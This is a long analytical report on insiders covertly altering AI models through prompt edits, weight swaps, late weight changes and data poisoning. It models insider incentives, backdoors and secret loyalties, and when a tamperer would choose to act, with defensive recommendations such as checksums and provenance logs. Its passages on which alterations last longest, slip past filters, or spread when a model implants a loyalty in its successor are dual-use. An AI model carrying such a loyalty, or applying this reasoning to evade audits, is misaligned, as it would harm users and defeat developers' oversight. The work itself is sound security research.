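# Covert changes to AI models: how durability affects insider incentives and security priorities

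## What covert model alterations are and how their lifetimes differ

A covert alteration is a deliberate, undisclosed and unauthorized change to how an AI model behaves. Insiders are best placed to make one. An insider is anyone with legitimate access to a developer's systems, from a junior engineer to the chief executive. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, treat such changes as failures of integrity, the part of information security concerned with keeping systems authentic and uncorrupted. They distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker's goals.

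A company that publishes a rule directing its model to favor the company's own products has produced a biased model, but not a covertly altered one, because customers and regulators can read the rule and object to it. They can't object to a covert change until somebody finds it. How long an undetected change lasts depends largely on the stage at which it entered the model. An edit to an instruction file may last days, while harmful documents in a training collection may affect several models in a row.

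### From training text to a working service

A large language model consists mainly of weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what the model does. In pre-training, the first and by far the largest training run, a program feeds the model a wide range of text, much of it from the public web, and adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the text better. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). No staff could read that much text.

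Pre-training produces a base model that continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. Post-training then shapes the model's behavior in a series of smaller stages. OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2025), describes training the base model on a broad set of ideal responses. Other stages reward the model for answers that people or automated graders prefer. Post-training also happens more often than pre-training. For example, the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT had received five major updates by May 2025.

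During training, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at one moment. For each checkpoint they record the validation loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text held back from training. Checkpoints let engineers compare versions and return to an earlier one. *Secretly Loyal AIs* (Banerjee, 2025) supposes that employees of a large developer can access a library of checkpoints, each with its own identifier.

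Someone then has to approve one version for release, which takes judgment as well as measurement. Before OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, some testers said the model seemed slightly "off". The company went ahead because of good results in A/B tests, in which different groups of users receive different versions, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an item in the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI.

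After approval, the developer's servers load the weights and run the model to answer users. The developer starts each conversation with a system prompt, which contains instructions in ordinary language about the model's role and limits. The servers add this text each time, so changes to it take effect without retraining.

### Five points of entry

The system prompt is the point of alteration closest to the user. Anyone with permission to edit the live text can change every conversation that starts afterwards, until a colleague rewrites the prompt for unrelated reasons. Banerjee counts such rewrites among the method's limits for an attacker. The edit is also readable. If the company keeps a change log, the log preserves the old wording, and outsiders sometimes get hold of the text. Fortune (2025) reported a claim by a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator that he had tricked GPT-4o into revealing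 its prompt and had compared the wording before and after OpenAI withdrew the April update.

A model swap replaces the approved weights in service with different ones, so the testing done on the approved model no longer applies to the model in use. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) is a self-described rough note from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. It suggests that frontier companies did not reliably prevent swaps as of January 2026 and that, if so, a swap is probably the easiest path to a secretly disloyal system. This is an informed guess, without evidence from inside any company. Defending against swaps is simple in principle, because a checksum, a short fingerprint computed from a file, changes when the file does. Banerjee and Aarne consider checksums of the weights, together with signed checkpoints,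 the most promising protection.

In a late weight change, someone with the right to modify a release candidate alters it near the end of training, and the altered version becomes the official model. Banerjee and Aarne rank direct tampering as a lower priority because it leaves clear signs. Deleting weights leaves zeros, and adding random noise makes the loss jump compared with the logged checkpoints. But both examples are crude sabotage. A little extra training on one narrow behavior need not disturb the loss on general text, and defenders would then depend on records of who ran which training job.

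The remaining two kinds are forms of data poisoning, which means placing harmful examples in training data so that the model learns an unwanted behavior. Most post-training data comes from private sources, so Banerjee and Aarne think poisoning it requires inside access, except at developers that train on user feedback. They also think companies probably vet this data less rigorously than web text, because companies expect poisoners to be outsiders. The poisoned examples are themselves evidence of tampering. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that monitoring the dataset reliably identified the poisoned samples in their experiments, although other researchers have disguised such samples far better.

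Someone can poison pre-training data without working at the company, because developers collect so much of it from public pages. But an outsider cannot control whether a filter will drop the text, whether the training run will include it, or what the model will learn from it. Banerjee and Aarne call this a "spray and pray" operation. An insider on the data team has better odds but still has to influence the model through a run of trillions of tokens and all the training that follows.

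| Alteration | Access needed | Effect begins | Ordinary event that ends it | Reversal | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt edit | Permission to edit the live prompt | Next conversation | Next rewrite of the prompt | Restore the old text | Readable wording; change log |
| Model swap | Control of the weights in service | When servers load the new file | Next approved release | Reload the approved checkpoint | Checksum mismatch; access logs |
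| Late change to the weights | Permission to modify a release candidate | On that candidate's release | A release built from an earlier checkpoint | Return to a checkpoint from before the change | Gap between checkpoints; training-job records |
| Poisoned post-training data | Write access to mostly private datasets | On release of the next post-trained model | Replacement of the dataset | Remove the data and repeat post-training | The examples, if the company kept them |
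| Poisoned pre-training data | None for public sources; data-team access gives more control | On release of a model from the next large run | Filtering or replacement of the text collection | Remove the data and pre-train again, or try to train the behavior out | A few documents among trillions of tokens |

How long a change lasts in calendar time depends on how often the developer updates the part that was altered. A prompt edit ends sooner at a company that revises its prompt every week than at one that leaves it alone for a quarter, while a text collection may stay in use for years. Lifetimes tend to lengthen down the table, but this pattern has a weakness. A change that enters early passes into everything the developer builds on it, but it also has to survive more later training. NIST cites studies in which hidden behaviors in pre-trained models persisted through later fine-tuning and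 safety training, though how strongly they persist varies between experiments.

An alteration can reach a later model generation in three ways. The developer may train the next model on a dataset that still contains the poisoned examples, or may start training from altered weights instead of a clean copy. The next model may also pick up the alteration by training on text the altered model wrote. In some experiments, a trait passed on this way even after filters had removed every explicit reference to it.

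Prompt edits and swaps normally don't carry over to later models. But if a company trains on conversations from when the altered system was live, even a change that lasted a week can leave traces in the data. Banerjee adds that if models come to learn continuously while in use, the idea of successive generations will stop making much sense and the routes will merge.

### Durability, detectability, reversibility, precision and delay

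Discussions of hidden changes often use words like "persistent" or "stealthy" to cover several different properties. Durability is how long an alteration keeps its effect through edits, further training and new model generations. Detectability is how likely a given defender is to find it in a given period. For example, a colleague who can read the change log may find in a minute a change that a customer could never confirm. Reversibility is how easily the developer can undo the change after finding it. Precision is how closely the result matches what the insider intended, without side effects. Delay is the time between making the change and its first effect.

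Security researchers drew similar distinctions before language models existed. *Surreptitiously Weakening Cryptographic Systems* (Schneier, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2015) uses "durability" to mean the difficulty of removing a weakness once defenders know about it, which is closer to poor reversibility here. One of the paper's cases shows how much these properties can differ within a single weakness. From September 2006 to May 2008, Debian-based operating systems shipped a faulty version of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. A maintainer had removed some lines that his debugging tools flagged as probable bugs, and the removal cut the randomness behind secret keys to 15 bits, or 32,768 possibilities. The fault took effect at once and went unnoticed for some twenty months. The repair was easy, but many systems did not get it promptly. The fault would have been a very imprecise weapon,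 because anyone could exploit it against any affected system.

These properties determine how long a change is active. Let E be the time from insertion until an ordinary event wipes the change out, F the time from insertion until someone finds it, R the time from discovery until it is reversed, and D the delay between insertion and the change taking effect. The change is then active for min(E, F + R) − D, or not at all if that is negative. In an invented example, a prompt edit that a colleague would have overwritten after 14 days, but that users notice on day 2 and the company reverts the same day, is active for 2 days. Poisoned pre-training data that would take effect after 240 days does nothing if the data team finds and removes it by day 100. If nobody finds it until day 600 and a clean replacement takes another 120 days, it is active for 480 days. A long delay therefore gives defenders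 time to find evidence of the change before it causes harm, which a prompt edit hardly does.

None of this determines how much risk the insider runs. *Defending Against Crypto Backdoors* (Schneier, 2013) lists low discoverability and high deniability as separate advantages for the spy who plants a backdoor, and an alteration can be easy to discover and still easy to deny. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 illustrates this, although it was accidental and not covert. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update went out on April 25 and made the model noticeably more sycophantic, so that it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI began rolling it back on April 28. The company blamed heavy reliance on short-term feedback from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and promised a stronger review process.

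Suppose that one employee had wanted that result and had deliberately increased the ratings' influence. The change was highly visible, but restoring an earlier version still took days. An investigator would have had little reason to look for a culprit, because there was an innocent technical explanation and flattery in general has no obvious beneficiary. Such an explanation is less convincing when someone clearly benefits from the altered behavior, as with the unauthorized edits in 2025 to the prompt of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI.

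### Backdoors and secret loyalties

The five kinds describe where a change enters. Two other terms cover most of the behaviors that worry researchers in an altered model.

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that appears only when a particular trigger is present, such as a phrase or a feature of the setting. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a coding model that introduces subtle vulnerabilities when context clues suggest it is working on US government software. The model otherwise behaves normally, so routine testing may never reveal the backdoor.

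A secret loyalty is an undisclosed, deliberately trained tendency to advance one actor's interests. The actor, whom the literature calls the principal, may be a state, a company or a single executive. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) contrasts this with emergent misalignment, in which a model acquires bad tendencies that nobody chose. Kwon and colleagues argue that because a loyalty has a specific beneficiary, defenders can look for it by testing how a model treats particular candidate principals.

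Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarizes how Kwon's group classifies loyalties on two dimensions. Activation breadth ranges from a narrow trigger that the attacker defines to the model's own continuous judgment of whether the moment is right. Action breadth ranges from one pre-specified act to whatever the model thinks will serve the principal.

A model that recommends a certain firm whenever a code word appears is narrow in both activation and action, and differs from an ordinary backdoor only in having a principal. A model that waits for a password and then pursues the principal's interests by its own judgment is narrow in activation and broad in action. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* treats these password cases as intermediate, because defenders still have a trigger to search for but face goal-directed conduct instead of a fixed response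 once it fires. A model that looks in every conversation for a chance to do one set thing is broad in activation and narrow in action. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* describes loyalties at the broad end of these dimensions as the most worrying.

Usage varies. Banerjee reserves "secretly loyal" for sophisticated conduct and excludes a model that merely drops its safety rules for anyone who enters a password. Forethought lists that kind of model as a separate threat, less worrying than a secret loyalty but possibly much harder to defend against. Under the definitions above, such a model is a backdoor without a principal.

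The breadth of a loyalty also affects how long it can last. A broader loyalty requires an insider to shape the model's dispositions more exactly, but poisoning pre-training data, the change with the longest potential reach, gives the least control over the result. Banerjee and Aarne are unsure whether pre-training poisoning can instill a sophisticated loyalty at all, and the evidence they cite for this kind of poisoning concerns basic backdoors.

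## How an insider's gains and risks depend on the kind of change

An insider considering a covert alteration has to weigh its possible gains against its possible losses. Economists have modeled such decisions since the 1960s. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) proposes that a person commits an offense if its expected utility (the satisfaction it brings, averaged over the possible outcomes) exceeds that of using the same time and resources elsewhere. On this view, people can become offenders because their benefits and costs differ from other people's, even if their basic motives are the same.

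Becker's expression for expected utility is

EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

In this formula, p is the probability of conviction, f is the punishment expressed as a sum of money, Y is the income from the offense, including any "psychic" income, and U converts income into satisfaction. Raising either p or f makes the offense less attractive. A single catch-all term covers everything else that affects the decision, such as honest earnings or a general reluctance to break the law.

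Whether the probability of punishment (p) or its size (f) matters more depends on the person's attitude to risk. A 50% chance of losing 10 and a 5% chance of losing 100 have the same expected loss. Becker shows that people who like risk respond more to a rise in the probability than to an equal percentage rise in the punishment, and that people who dislike risk do the opposite. He cites two studies of seven felonies in US states, which usually found a stronger response to probability. Those felonies included robbery and burglary, so the finding is weak evidence about salaried engineers, who have good jobs to lose and may well dislike risk.

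A developer can do more about p than about f. It can dismiss or sue an employee, but courts and legislators decide any further penalty. Banerjee and Aarne say the US Economic Espionage Act clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. Prosecutors would probably bring other cases under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but Banerjee and Aarne know of no court that has tested whether that law covers employees who subvert a model using their legitimate access.

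### Adding lifetime to the calculation

An insider who covertly alters a model benefits for as long as the change stays active, whereas a burglar gains only once. Discovery ends that benefit and exposes the insider to punishment. The expression min(E, F + R) − D gives a change's active time once all the dates are known, but an insider has to decide beforehand, knowing only the odds.

The simplest assumption is that discovery and accidental erasure each arrive at a steady monthly rate, d for discovery and e for erasure. A rate of 2 means that the event arrives after half a month on average, and a rate of 0.02 means that it takes 50 months. Let a be the chance that the change works as intended and D the delay in months, and suppose that the company repairs the model as soon as it finds the change. Then

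expected months of effect = a × exp(−(d + e)D) / (d + e)

When a change can be either discovered or erased, it lasts 1/(d + e) months on average. It survives the delay with probability exp(−(d + e)D). Because the rates are steady, a change that has already survived six months has the same expected remaining life as a new one, so its expected time in place after the delay is the product of these two terms. The chance that discovery comes before erasure is d / (d + e).

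The insider's net payoff is then

v × (expected months of effect) − d / (d + e) × t × P

where v is the value of one month of effect, t is the chance of attribution (tracing a discovered alteration to the person who made it) and P is the penalty. Becker's single probability p has become two, because an alteration that the company finds but cannot pin on anyone brings no punishment. If v is 1, the penalty is also in months of effect, so a penalty of 10 would cancel the benefit of ten active months. Simple subtraction like this describes someone indifferent to risk.

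The numbers below are purely illustrative and do not come from measurements at any company.

| | Prompt edit | Poisoned data |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of working as intended (a) | 0.95 | 0.3 |
| Delay in months (D) | 0 | 6 |
| Monthly discovery rate (d) | 2 | 0.02 |
| Monthly erasure rate (e) | 1 | 0.05 |
| Expected months of effect | 0.32 | 2.8 |
| Chance of discovery before erasure | 67% | 29% |

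The prompt edit almost always works, but its expected effect is under ten days. The poisoned data fails outright 70% of the time and has a 34% chance of being discovered or erased before it could take effect. Its expected effect is still about nine times that of the prompt edit, with less than half the risk of discovery.

If attribution and penalty are the same for the prompt edit and the poisoned data, the poisoned data is the better choice for the insider at any level of punishment. The expected penalty after discovery, t × P, cancels the insider's gain when it equals a × exp(−(d + e)D) / d, which is about 0.5 months of effect for the prompt edit and 9.9 for the poisoned data. A uniform sanction would therefore have to be about twenty times harsher to deter the poisoning than to deter the prompt edit.

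The erasure rate e affects that threshold only if the change takes effect after a delay. Without a delay, more frequent rewriting shortens the benefit and the period of exposure in the same proportion. A company that rewrites its prompt every week therefore limits the harm from an illicit edit but does not make the edit less worth the risk for the insider.

The ranking can reverse when penalties and deniability differ. Suppose the prompt edit could pass for clumsy wording, so only one discovery in ten leads to a finding against its author, and the penalty is a reprimand as bad for the insider as losing 2 months of effect. The net payoff is then 0.32 − 0.67 × 0.1 × 2, or about 0.18. Suppose also that the poisoned dataset contains hundreds of examples favoring the same company, which is hard to explain as an accident, so half of all discoveries lead to the culprit, and that prosecution is as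 bad as losing 24 months of effect. The net payoff is then 2.8 − 0.29 × 0.5 × 24, or about −0.6, so this insider would choose the prompt edit.

How easily an insider can deny making a change depends partly on the kind of change and partly on the records the company keeps. A log that ties each prompt edit to a named account may identify the author within an hour, while a change to a dataset assembled by several teams and an outside vendor may leave dozens of suspects.

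Constant rates are the least realistic assumption in this calculation. Discovery tends to cluster around audits and releases, and it should become more likely once users can see the altered behavior. Assuming instant repair also understates the insider's gain from poisoned pre-training data, since a company might keep serving the compromised model while it trains a replacement.

The damage from a covert change can outlast the change, so counting only the months it was in effect understates the harm. Banerjee and Aarne open their report with an invented scenario in which a coding model plants subtle flaws in American software for nine months. Replacing the model does not repair the flawed code, and the victims have to rewrite systems because they can no longer tell safe code from compromised code. A month of planting such flaws would be worth far more to an attacker than a month of slanted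 product recommendations.

### When the evidence outlasts the effect

The risk term d / (d + e) also implicitly assumes that erasure ends the danger to the insider. This is true only if the evidence disappears along with the effect. An engineer may replace a poisoned dataset for unrelated reasons while a copy of the old one stays in storage, where an auditor could open it three years later.

A small addition to the formula covers this case. Let K be the number of months for which the company keeps its records after erasure, and h the monthly rate at which someone examining those records would find the change. The total chance of discovery becomes

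d / (d + e) + e / (d + e) × (1 − exp(−hK))

Suppose the company keeps records of the poisoned data for five years and h equals the original discovery rate of 0.02. The chance that someone eventually discovers the change rises from 29% to 78%. The change's expected effect is still 2.8 months, because the records don't lead to earlier removal, but the expected penalty needed to cancel the gain falls from 9.9 months to about 3.6. A defender who cannot shorten the life of a durable change can therefore still make it much less worthwhile for an insider. The same policy raises the chance that someone discovers the prompt edit only from 67% to 90%, since that edit was usually discovered before it was erased.

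The records have to include old copies of the data, which raise the chance of discovering tampering, and a log of who wrote to the dataset, which raises the chance of identifying who did it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording every modification, filter and transformation of training data so that investigators can work backward if compromised data comes to light. They suggest storing these records where they can't be changed once written. Such logs are provenance records, meaning tamper-resistant accounts of where data or weights came from and who changed them.

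Equivalent records for the weights are harder to keep. Banerjee and Aarne would like developers to store the weights, data batches and other details at every step of training, but they concede that this would probably overwhelm storage. Training also gives slightly different results each time, so auditors who cannot reproduce a run may struggle to rule out tampering. A saved copy of a poisoned dataset can contain readable evidence against its author, whereas an unexplained difference between two checkpoints may only raise suspicion.

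Late discovery is also a limited deterrent. Some insiders will have left the company or the country by the time anyone looks, and most people care less about a penalty five years away than one next month. An insider with the authority to delete the records can reduce K to zero, which is a temptation for anyone senior enough to set the retention policy. However, h may rise over the years, because investigators can apply detection methods that did not exist when the insider acted.

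### Are data-level changes slow and hard to aim?

Changes made through data are often considered slow and imprecise, which would make them poor tools even if they last. This is largely true of pre-training, where poisoning is so uncertain that Banerjee and Aarne call it "spray and pray".

Steering what poisoned text does to a model seems harder than getting enough of it past a filter. Banerjee and Aarne consider a model trained on 100 trillion tokens, with a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned text. They start from an experiment in which about 287,000 poisoned tokens were enough to create a simple backdoor. The filter would raise the required amount to 287 million tokens, which is still only 0.00029% of the training data. The experiment used far smaller models, so this is an extrapolation, but it suggests that filters alone will not keep out a crude backdoor.

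Data poisoning's reputation for being slow and imprecise fits post-training data much less well. Developers repeat post-training often, so the delay may be only weeks. Banerjee and Aarne also expect insiders to succeed more often there, because their access lets them study the filters. An insider who can write to those datasets gives up little speed, and gives up much less precision than someone scattering documents across the web.

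Even for pre-training, low precision changes the insider's ranking only if it is severe. With the other illustrative numbers unchanged, the poisoned data has a greater expected effect than the prompt edit unless its chance of working falls below about 3% or its delay exceeds about 37 months. Urgency changes the ranking much more easily. If the insider's goal might lapse at any time, because an election passes or a rival product launches, the monthly rate of lapsing is added to d + e in the formula. The prompt edit then has the greater expected effect once the goal is likely to matter for less than about six months.

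Research on state hacking reaches a similar conclusion about urgency. In *The Subversive Trilemma*, Maschmeyer (2021) argues that cyber operations work by subversion, meaning the secret exploitation of a system's weaknesses to turn it against its owner. He writes that attackers want speed (a short time from the start of an operation to its effects), intensity (severe effects on many targets), and control (over both the system and the results produced through it). Improving one tends to weaken the others, and Maschmeyer holds that nobody can maximize more than two at once. In a reply to a critic, Maschmeyer (2022) adds that such operations become less attractive as the goal becomes more important and more urgent.

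The trade-off arises because hackers need time to learn how an unfamiliar system works, haste leads to mistakes, and reaching more targets gives more victims a chance to notice. Maschmeyer's example is Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges. It took about five years to develop, and a Belarusian antivirus firm discovered it after it had spread, apparently by accident, well beyond the plant.

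He tested the theory on five Russian operations against Ukraine. The two attacks on the power grid took 19 and 31 months to prepare, and the defenders reversed the disruption within 6 hours and 75 minutes respectively. NotPetya, destructive malware released in 2017, took only 6 months and permanently destroyed data on a very large scale, but it also caused unintended collateral damage. Long preparation clearly did not ensure a lasting effect. Five operations in one conflict can illustrate this pattern, but they do little to prove it. Maschmeyer's 2024 book, which Ewbank (2025) reviewed, extends the framework to Cold War covert operations.

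The trilemma applies only partly to insiders. Much of the delay Maschmeyer describes comes from breaking in and learning the system, but an employee already has access and knows the system. A system prompt edit also looks like a counterexample, because it takes effect at once in every conversation and gives the model fairly exact written instructions. But the insider gives up secrecy, since colleagues and users can notice the change almost immediately.

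Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, had already argued that secrecy belongs in the theory as a fourth variable, and that attackers choose how much of it to seek. He contrasts the Russian intrusion through the software company SolarWinds, in which the attackers put secrecy ahead of speed, with Chinese teams that broke into more than 30,000 email servers and made little effort to hide. With secrecy included, a prompt edit no longer looks exceptional, because it falls at the fast, visible end of a range that has poisoned pre-training data at the slow, hidden end.

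Healey also thinks the theory underrates operations that reach many victims through one point of entry. The SolarWinds intrusion gave the attackers access to 18,000 organizations, of which they exploited just over a hundred. A widely used AI model offers similar reach, because a single alteration reaches everyone the model serves. A backdoor would also affect only a small share of those it reaches, because most users never meet the trigger and so have nothing to notice. This lowers the discovery rate but also makes the effect smaller, which would appear in the payoff formula as a lower d and a lower v.

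### Junior staff, executives and recruited insiders

An alteration that is worth the risk for one insider can be far too risky for another. Banerjee and Aarne say that junior researchers and engineers who train models have direct access to datasets, training systems and weights, and attract less attention than executives do. But their authority is narrow. An engineer with access to one dataset can poison it, but usually has no say over which filters run or who reviews the release. Good logs would also narrow the suspects to a handful of people. Banerjee and Aarne expect insiders who are caught to face criminal prosecution and civil liability, and junior staff face that penalty in full.

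Executives can hide their actions more easily than other insiders because they can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence the internal reviews that might expose them. This can lower the formula's terms for discovery, attribution and perhaps the penalty. Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen's emissions cheating as precedents for powerful leaders with too little oversight. Volkswagen agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion to settle the emissions allegations. Because all three frauds became public, they don't show how often executives avoid exposure.

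Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) goes further and treats the leaders of AI projects as the most likely source of secret loyalties. A chief executive could demand unmonitored access to the most capable systems, citing productivity or legal liability, and staff would find it hard to refuse. The report also gives a reason to doubt this, since training a prominent model to have a secret loyalty still took so much technical work in 2025 that it was very difficult to do unnoticed. Few executives could do that work themselves, and every engineer they enlisted would be a potential witness. Forethought expects this obstacle to shrink as AI systems take over building AI.

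For now, the easiest change for executives to make is probably one that looks like an ordinary instruction. An executive's request to reword the system prompt needs little explanation, and the person who carries it out may take it for company policy. Banerjee and Aarne remark that the line between editorial standards and enforced loyalty is already blurred in human organizations. Executives can exploit that ambiguity in a way that junior engineers cannot.

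A foreign state that recruits an insider can add expertise, money and patience to the access the insider's job provides. Banerjee and Aarne judge states the most likely to attack the integrity of AI systems and insiders moderately likely to, although the two groups overlap when an intelligence service recruits an employee. Both ratings are qualitative expert judgments. States can wait years for a result, so slow, durable changes suit them better than they suit an employee with a short-lived goal.

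If the operation fails, the recruit faces prison under the law that most clearly applies to such cases, while the state faces diplomatic damage and possible sanctions. A state may therefore press for a riskier change than its recruit would choose alone, and would have to use enough money, protection or pressure to persuade the recruit. A promised way out of the country could directly lower the recruit's expected penalty.

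Money alone is a weaker motive for altering a model than it might seem. Banerjee and Aarne leave criminal groups off their list of main threats because stealing a model's weights or running ransomware pays better. They consider whether an attacker could bias the models that investors use and profit from the price movements, but think this too unreliable and complicated to be worth the effort. This fits Becker's rule that people compare an offense with other uses of their time. An engineer seeking to profit from privileged access would probably make more by selling secrets, and one with a competitive salary has a good deal to lose by doing either.

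### Grievance and ideology

Banerjee and Aarne list ideology, foreign recruitment and personal grievance as insiders' motives. A cost-benefit model describes recruited insiders reasonably well, but it describes ideological and aggrieved insiders less well. Becker's framework can formally include their motives, since psychic income can include the pleasure of revenge and the catch-all term can include a person's willingness to break the law. But if an analyst can adjust those terms afterwards to fit whatever someone did, the terms do little to predict what that person will do next.

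An insider with a grievance who wants to humiliate an employer may even hope that the public discovers the change. With the earlier illustrative numbers, and ignoring penalties, such an insider would prefer the prompt edit to the poisoned data if they valued exposure more than about 6.6 months of effect. Better detection would make the edit more attractive to them, and only the risk of being identified and punished would count against it.

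Penalties may not deter committed ideologues, who may value the result so highly that no available penalty outweighs it, or may take pride in accepting punishment. They may also want a single decisive act, in which case how long the change lasts matters less than whether it is still in place on the day they need it. Under the illustrative rates, poisoned data that works at all has roughly a 43% chance of surviving twelve months, while the prompt edit has almost no chance.

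Ordinary calculation also goes wrong, because insiders cannot know the true discovery rate when only failed concealments become public. Becker notes that his approach does not require perfect knowledge, so it allows for mistaken estimates, but people then respond to the rate they believe in. A safeguard that insiders don't know about may therefore fail to deter them, even if it catches one.

Becker's model also describes how the number of offenses changes across a whole population. A government can count a one-third fall in burglary as a success, but an AI developer cannot rely on deterrence that works on nearly everyone. A few hundred people may have the relevant access, and one of them may be enough to compromise a model that millions use.

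## When an insider would act, and how a change could outlive one model

The payoff formula treats the time of insertion as fixed, but an insider also chooses when to act. Someone with access today could alter the current model or wait for one that is more capable, more widely used or better able to pass the alteration on to its successors. Waiting means giving up any gain from altering the current model, but it avoids losing a valuable opportunity for the sake of a minor one.

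### Three generations of models

In October 2025 Banerjee used a thought experiment with three imaginary models to show why an insider who wanted a lasting secret loyalty would probably wait. Agent-A arrives in 2030 and cannot reliably build a loyalty into another model. Agent-B arrives in 2031 and can barely do so, and Agent-C arrives in 2032 and can do it easily. The insider has a version of each that follows any instruction.

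If the insider alters Agent-A by hand, the loyalty is lost when the company moves to Agent-B, and the insider has to do the work again. If the insider instead waits and has Agent-B alter itself, Agent-B can alter Agent-C without further human help, and the evidence from that later step may not point to anyone. But Agent-B is barely capable of this, so it would probably need a lot of time and computing power to find a reliable method, which gives the company more chances to notice. Banerjee therefore expects the insider to wait until a model like Agent-C exists.

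Each time an insider has to repeat an insertion, the company gets another chance to catch them. Suppose that chance is 20% per insertion, independently of the others. The insider then gets through four insertions uncaught with probability 0.8⁴, or 41%. With a single insertion that lasts for all four generations, the probability is 80%. This comparison slightly overstates the advantage of a lasting change, since auditors can examine every model that inherits it. The last column below allows for a 5% chance of discovery in each later generation.

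| Generations affected | New insertion each time | One lasting insertion | One lasting insertion, with later audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 64% | 80% | 76% |
| 3 | 51% | 80% | 72% |
| 4 | 41% | 80% | 69% |

The lasting change keeps its advantage as long as auditors are less likely to find an inherited loyalty than to catch someone inserting a new one. If both chances are 20%, the two strategies carry the same risk. The lasting change can also fail to carry over to the next model, in which case the insider loses the benefit but faces no added risk.

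None of this yet shows that waiting is better than acting now, because the insider could alter Agent-A today and Agent-C in two years. For waiting to make sense, getting caught early has to cost more than the early alteration is worth. Let q be the chance of getting caught, g the gain from altering the present model, W the value of the later opportunity and P the penalty. Acting now and again later is worth (1 − q)(g + W) − qP, while waiting is worth W. The insider should act now only if

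g > q / (1 − q) × (W + P)

If q is 20%, the insider has to gain more than a quarter of W + P from the present model for acting to be worthwhile. If the later opportunity (W) is worth 10 and the penalty (P) is 2, in the insider's own units, that gain has to exceed 3.

Banerjee thinks the models of 2025 fell far below any such threshold. An insider who made Claude 4 Opus, an Anthropic model released that year, loyal to the company's chief executive would have gained almost nothing except knowledge of whether the method worked. The model was not clever enough to advance the executive's interests, and it would have hidden the loyalty so badly that users would soon have exposed it.

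The argument is weaker in assuming that a loyalty disappears unless the model itself passes it on, because reused data or weights can also carry an alteration into the next generation. This inheritance is haphazard and probably works better for a simple backdoor than for a loyalty that depends on good judgment. An insider who wants only a backdoor therefore has less reason to wait for Agent-C.

### Using or holding a covert resource

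Axelrod and Iliev (2014) studied a similar problem in *Timing of cyber conflict*. They asked when a state or criminal group that has found a secret way into a target's computers should use it. They call the means of entry a resource, which may include an insider, and describe it by two probabilities. Stealth is the chance that the resource will still work next year if its owner uses it now, and persistence is the same chance if its owner doesn't use it.

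Stealth and persistence both depend partly on the target, because a vigilant company finds intruders sooner and repairs flaws faster. Axelrod and Iliev cite research in which attacks through previously unknown software flaws lasted 312 days on average, and in which other people independently rediscovered only 3–5% of the flaws found in two web browsers over three years. A secret flaw like those in the browsers would have had a persistence close to 1.

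The owner knows what is at stake this year but knows only the odds for future years. The best policy is therefore a threshold: use the resource when the stakes reach a certain level, and otherwise hold it. Let c be the chance that a year's stakes reach the threshold, G the average stakes when they do, and w the present worth of a dollar a year from now. The value of the resource is then

V = c × G / [(1 − w × persistence) + c × w × (persistence − stealth)]

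The best threshold follows from comparing the two choices in a single year. Using the resource brings today's stakes plus w × stealth × V, and holding it brings w × persistence × V. So the owner should use it when

today's stakes > w × (persistence − stealth) × V

The right-hand side is what the owner gives up by using the resource. In Axelrod and Iliev's example, the roll of a die sets each year's stakes, and w is 0.9. With persistence 0.8 and stealth 0.4, the best policy gives V = 5.77. The right-hand side is then about 2.1, so the owner should act on a roll of 3 or more. If persistence is only 0.1 and stealth is 0.05, the owner should act on any roll, because the resource will probably be useless next year. With persistence 1 and stealth 0.5, the owner should wait for a roll of 4 or more.

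High stealth has the opposite effect. If persistence stays at 0.8 and stealth also rises to 0.8, the owner loses nothing by using the resource and should use it every year. Rare, very large stakes favor waiting. If the faces of the die are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the owner of the original resource should now wait for stakes of at least 8, the fourth face instead of the third. If the stakes never vary, as for a thief who sells stolen card numbers, Axelrod and Iliev advise using the resource as soon and as long as possible.

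Stuxnet, one of Axelrod and Iliev's cases, relied on four previously unknown flaws. Somebody might have repaired any of them, so it probably had low persistence. Its designers had made it stealthy enough to escape detection for 17 months, and they considered it urgent to delay Iran's nuclear program. The model predicts prompt use under these conditions, and Axelrod and Iliev think that is apparently what happened.

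China's halt to rare-earth exports in 2010 is their example of a mistake. China controlled 97% of the world's exports of these minerals, and other countries had been content to close their own mines. China stopped exports after Japan detained a fishing boat captain, and Japan released him within three days. Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere. China had used up its leverage on a fairly small dispute, when it might have kept it for many more years.

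The comparison with AI models fits best when a backdoor is in place but nobody has triggered it. Its persistence is the chance that it survives a year of retraining and audits. Its stealth is lower, because triggering it produces conduct that monitors can flag and victims can report, so the holder should save it for something important. Axelrod and Iliev warn defenders, by the same reasoning, that quiet periods with low stakes reveal little about how vulnerable they are. A developer that has found no secret loyalties can't tell from that whether nobody has planted any or the planters are waiting.

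The comparison also applies, more loosely, to an insider who has not acted yet. The resource is then the insider's access, and its persistence is the chance that a year later the insider will still have the job and the permissions, and the controls will still be weak.

But the analogy has gaps. In the model, the stakes rise and fall at random, while the value of a loyal AI system probably grows as AI improves, which favors waiting even without rare events. A state whose intrusion fails usually loses little more than the intrusion, but an employee may lose a career or go to prison, so the expected penalty belongs on the right-hand side of the rule. The model also assumes that the resource works, but an insider may not find out that an alteration has failed until they need it.

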